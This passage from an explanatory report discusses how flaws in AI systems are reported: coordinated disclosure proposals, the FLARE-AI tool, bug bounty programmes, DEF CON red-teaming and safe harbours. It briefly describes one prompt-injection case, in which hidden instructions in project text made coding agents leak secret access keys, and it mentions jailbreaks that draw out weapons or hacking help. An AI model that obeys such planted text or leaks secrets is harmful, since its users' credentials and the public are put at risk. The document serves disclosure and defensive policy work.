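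Companies that prepared on time also lose money because of the delay. If a company spent €40,400 to be ready by August 2026 and its rival waited 16 months, the early spending would cost the company about €3,200 in interest at 6% a year. The loss would be larger if the company also paid for yearly upkeep or had to redo the work to meet the final standards. It might recover some of the money by winning customers who want evidence of good security.

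The case for delay is strong for formal conformity assessments, since a company can hardly prove that it meets an undefined level of security. It is weaker for basic precautions, because the UK code and the ETSI standard already covered threat assessment, supplier checks and testing before release. Lawmakers could have required such steps in 2026 and postponed only the full assessment, though small firms would then have had to adapt to new rules twice.

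The late decision may also lead companies to take the next deadline less seriously, because those that counted on an extension last time got one. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another.

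## Reporting of flaws by independent researchers and the public

A researcher who discovers that hidden text in a CV fools a hiring program can report the flaw to its maker without waiting for the EU's security requirements to take effect. But the maker may have no address for such reports, and its terms of use may forbid the test that revealed it. The same trick may also work on rival programs, and nobody is responsible for warning their makers.

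In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors, proposed a better way to report flaws in AI systems. Its lead author, Shayne Longpre of MIT, called the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West", according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. The paper argues that developers cannot find every important flaw themselves. Stanford HAI, a university institute, explains that many flaws appear only once millions of people are using a model. "Flaw" here includes harmful mental health advice as well as leaked passwords.

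### A common form, a safe harbour and a coordination centre

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a post by Longpre and Appel (2025), summarises a plan they wrote with others. Everyone who finds a flaw would fill in the same form, whichever company built the model. The reporter would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and list the policies it violates. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, the reporter should also state how often the bad output appears.

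Each developer would run a disclosure programme with clear rules for testing and a way to report flaws anonymously. The developer would also promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke those rules, a protection known as a safe harbour.

A new Disclosure Coordination Center would then pass each report to everyone affected, possibly including other developers, app makers and government agencies. It would publish the flaw after a delay. Longpre and Appel consider this necessary because a flaw in one model often exists in similar ones.

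### One attack on three companies' agents

Security researcher Aonan Guan found that instructions hidden in ordinary project text could make coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub reveal secret access keys. He had to deal with each company separately.

Anthropic received his report in October 2025, rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid him $100. GitHub first dismissed the finding as a known issue but later paid $500, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Google paid $1,337, as Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports.

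None of the three published a warning or gave the flaw a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue that security scanners use to recognise known flaws. Customers running an older version of an agent might therefore never have learned they were exposed.

In August 2026, researchers from the security firm Novee presented related weaknesses in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic assigned a CVE this time, according to *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026).

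Under the 2025 proposal, Guan's discovery might have gone as follows:

1. Guan fills in one form, naming the three agents and how often the attack works on each.
2. The coordination centre sends it to the three companies and to other makers of agents that read text from strangers, including OpenAI.
3. The companies test their products while the centre sets a date for publication, which it can postpone if a company needs longer.
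4. The centre publishes the flaw, and customers learn which versions to replace.

OpenAI could then have checked its own agent months before Novee's presentation. GitHub would also have found it harder to dismiss the report if Anthropic had already confirmed a similar flaw. But the centre could not have forced companies to fix flaws, and a company that disagreed about the severity could still have done very little.

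### A tool that can reach only a few recipients

Longpre and many of the same authors have since built part of this scheme. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 questions and classified flaws in incompatible ways.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a flaw affecting many models might concern a dozen organisations, and that reporting it to all of them could take a day or more. For an eight-hour day, that is about 40 minutes per form.

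FLARE-AI replaces these forms with one. It has up to 30 questions, six of them required, and shows only those relevant to the case. The reporter can download the completed report or choose who receives it. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to changes. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

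When FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. It also doesn't produce the official reports that regulators require, so a developer can't use it to meet California's requirement to report incidents.

A government database might reach more people. In June, three members of Congress introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), under which NIST would run a voluntary national reporting programme. NIST would also help develop common definitions and standards, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*.

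### Where the comparison with software breaks down

The proposal adapts coordinated disclosure, an established practice in software security. A researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it and then publishes. The private period keeps the flaw from attackers, while the prospect of publication gives the company a reason to fix it quickly. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has managed this process since 1988 for flaws that affect several companies (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*).

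AI is now shortening the time that flaws are kept private. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws it finds in other organisations' software after 30 days instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic argues that AI speeds up repairs and makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. It will allow longer for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

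Anthropic is much stricter about some flaws in its own models. Its bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose a jailbreak without its consent, even after it has been fixed. The best argument for this rule is that a jailbreak Anthropic has fixed may still work on a competitor's model. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the confidentiality agreement leaves it unclear whether a researcher may warn that competitor, so the rule could leave the competitor's model vulnerable for longer.

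A shared flaw also makes it hard to choose a publication date. If the coordinator publishes as soon as the first company fixes the flaw, attackers can use the details against the others. Waiting for the slowest company leaves everyone's customers uninformed for longer, and an attacker may discover the flaw in the meantime.

Many flaws in AI models cannot be fixed completely. A programmer can often fix a program by correcting the faulty lines, but a jailbreak exploits behaviour that a model learned in training. More training or a filter may make the attack succeed less often without stopping it. OpenAI's safety bounty pays only for flaws with clear steps to fix them, not for suggestions for general product improvements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*.

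It can also be hard to tell a flaw from an ordinary mistake. OpenAI requires that prompt injections reported to its safety bounty work at least half the time. This spares staff from chasing accidents, but an attacker can try again:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − success rate)^(number of attempts)

An injection that works 10% of the time would fall far below OpenAI's threshold, yet it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A better rule would also account for how easily an attacker can repeat the attempt and how much damage one success would do.

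### What companies pay for

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI increased its rewards for ordinary security flaws in November 2026. OpenAI's separate safety bounty, launched in March, pays much less, as SecurityWeek reports. OpenAI also runs a private programme for reporting universal jailbreaks that could help someone misuse biology.

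| Programme | What it accepts | Highest reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | The public |
| OpenAI, safety | Misuse of its agents, leaks of company secrets and evasion of account restrictions | $7,500 | The public |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Researchers whose applications OpenAI accepts |
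| Anthropic, hacking (August 2026) | Jailbreaks that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5 | None | The public |

OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 209 reports by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). A year later the total was 409, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The programme rewarded almost as many reports in that year as in its first two. Researchers may have searched harder, OpenAI may have accepted more reports, or its products may have had more flaws. The totals don't show which, and because they omit rejected reports, they also don't show how often OpenAI confirms the reports it receives.

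Most AI companies offer less. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 of them. About 40% paid bounties, while 36% had no public way to report a flaw at all. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Those policies treated different flaws very differently:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
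| Extracting a model's design or weights | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements ("hallucinations") | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and the policies date from August 2025 or earlier, but the pattern suggests that companies are most willing to reward reports of flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' accounts. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public AI incidents. Most of these incidents concerned harmful content, so ordinary users are most likely to notice the problems that bounty programmes often exclude.

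Google will start automatically publishing flaw reports that are submitted from December 1, 2026 and earn at least $10,000, 30 days after the flaw is fixed, according to its *Expanding Transparency*. Guan's $1,337 reward would have been well below that threshold. The size of a reward is a poor guide to what the public needs to know, since Anthropic paid him only $100 for a flaw it considered critical.

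### Public red-teaming at DEF CON

Companies have also invited the public to attack their models at events. In August 2023, more than 2,000 people at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, attacked language models from eight companies. The event had far more participants than a company's own red team has members, but each participant had less than an hour, too little time to develop a sophisticated attack.

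It also didn't create a lasting way to report flaws. According to Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024), companies still had no standard process for receiving reports a year later, and many reports described odd sequences of questions that few other people would try. Zhu and colleagues say that hundreds of red-teamers at DEF CON later helped test the ideas behind FLARE-AI.

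### Sorting reports, many of them written by machines

Google receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, because researchers now use AI to find and describe flaws. If duplicates have lengthened as much as other reports, Google has 45 times as much duplicate text to sort. Software can do some of the sorting. Duplicates also have some value, because ten people reporting the same flaw is a sign that attackers could find it too.

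A tool that makes reporting easier may add to the work of the companies that receive the reports. Suppose someone uses FLARE-AI to send a mistaken report to 12 companies, and each spends half an hour rejecting it. The reporter saves most of a day, but the companies together lose six hours. A coordination centre with its own experts could check the report once before forwarding it, though someone would have to pay them.

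Collecting reports in one place also creates a target for thieves, because a list of unfixed flaws is useful to attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally. Researchers can also leak flaws themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that some will publish a dangerous jailbreak if a company ignores them, whether for attention, for revenge or to force a quick fix.

### Legal risk and unpaid work

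Terms of use often forbid methods researchers need, such as automated data collection. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues examined, 67% of those mentioning AI risks included a safe harbour (a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers), compared with 18% of the rest. But a safe harbour written for security research may not protect someone who tests for jailbreaks if the company excludes jailbreaks from its programme.

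In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research and to exempt it from some of their terms. They also promise to support researchers who face legal claims from others. The protection covers only systems the company owns or controls, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026). Guan would have needed a separate promise from each company whose agent he tested.

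Brundage and colleagues recommend that safe harbours protect only researchers who disclose responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. Companies could promise such protection without waiting for a law, but their promises cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. This matters most for child sexual abuse material, where keeping the evidence may itself be a crime. FLARE-AI therefore does not accept such reports and directs people to the proper authorities.

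Much of the work is also unpaid. Anthropic offers no money for reports of hacking jailbreaks, and users who flag a bad chatbot answer usually get nothing either. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence that its model would give detailed instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

Google has argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. It prefers to receive reports through buttons in its products because repairs need long-term work by several kinds of experts. Other companies said in their policies that some supposed flaws were expected behaviour, had no measurable effect on security or could not be reproduced.

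The point about sessions is convincing for a rude poem but not for weapons instructions, which can harm people who have never used the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's buttons and found a way to report a single bad answer, but not to describe the method behind a jailbreak.

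Companies have a stronger case for confidentiality while they are fixing a flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but want researchers to be free to describe their findings in general terms afterwards and to warn governments and other affected developers at any time. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. This seems a reasonable compromise, since the public can learn that a safeguard failed without learning how to defeat it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has an interest in the subject but also relies on the companies he criticises.

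Anthropic's programme for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking already comes close to these terms. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also inform other companies, and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over its hacking abilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see this as a sign that a company's openness depends more on outside pressure than on the severity of a risk.

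### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read a company's disclosure policy and see which flaws it excludes. A researcher with an account can repeat an old attack to see whether it still works, but a failed attempt doesn't prove the company has fixed the flaw. If an attack works 10% of the time, there is about a 35% chance that ten independent attempts will all fail even if the company has changed nothing.

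Outsiders usually cannot see how many reports a company rejected, how it judged their severity or how long repairs took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to publish such figures for each model. The public would still learn little from them about models that only staff can use, or about protections it never encounters, such as two-person approval for copying a model's weights.
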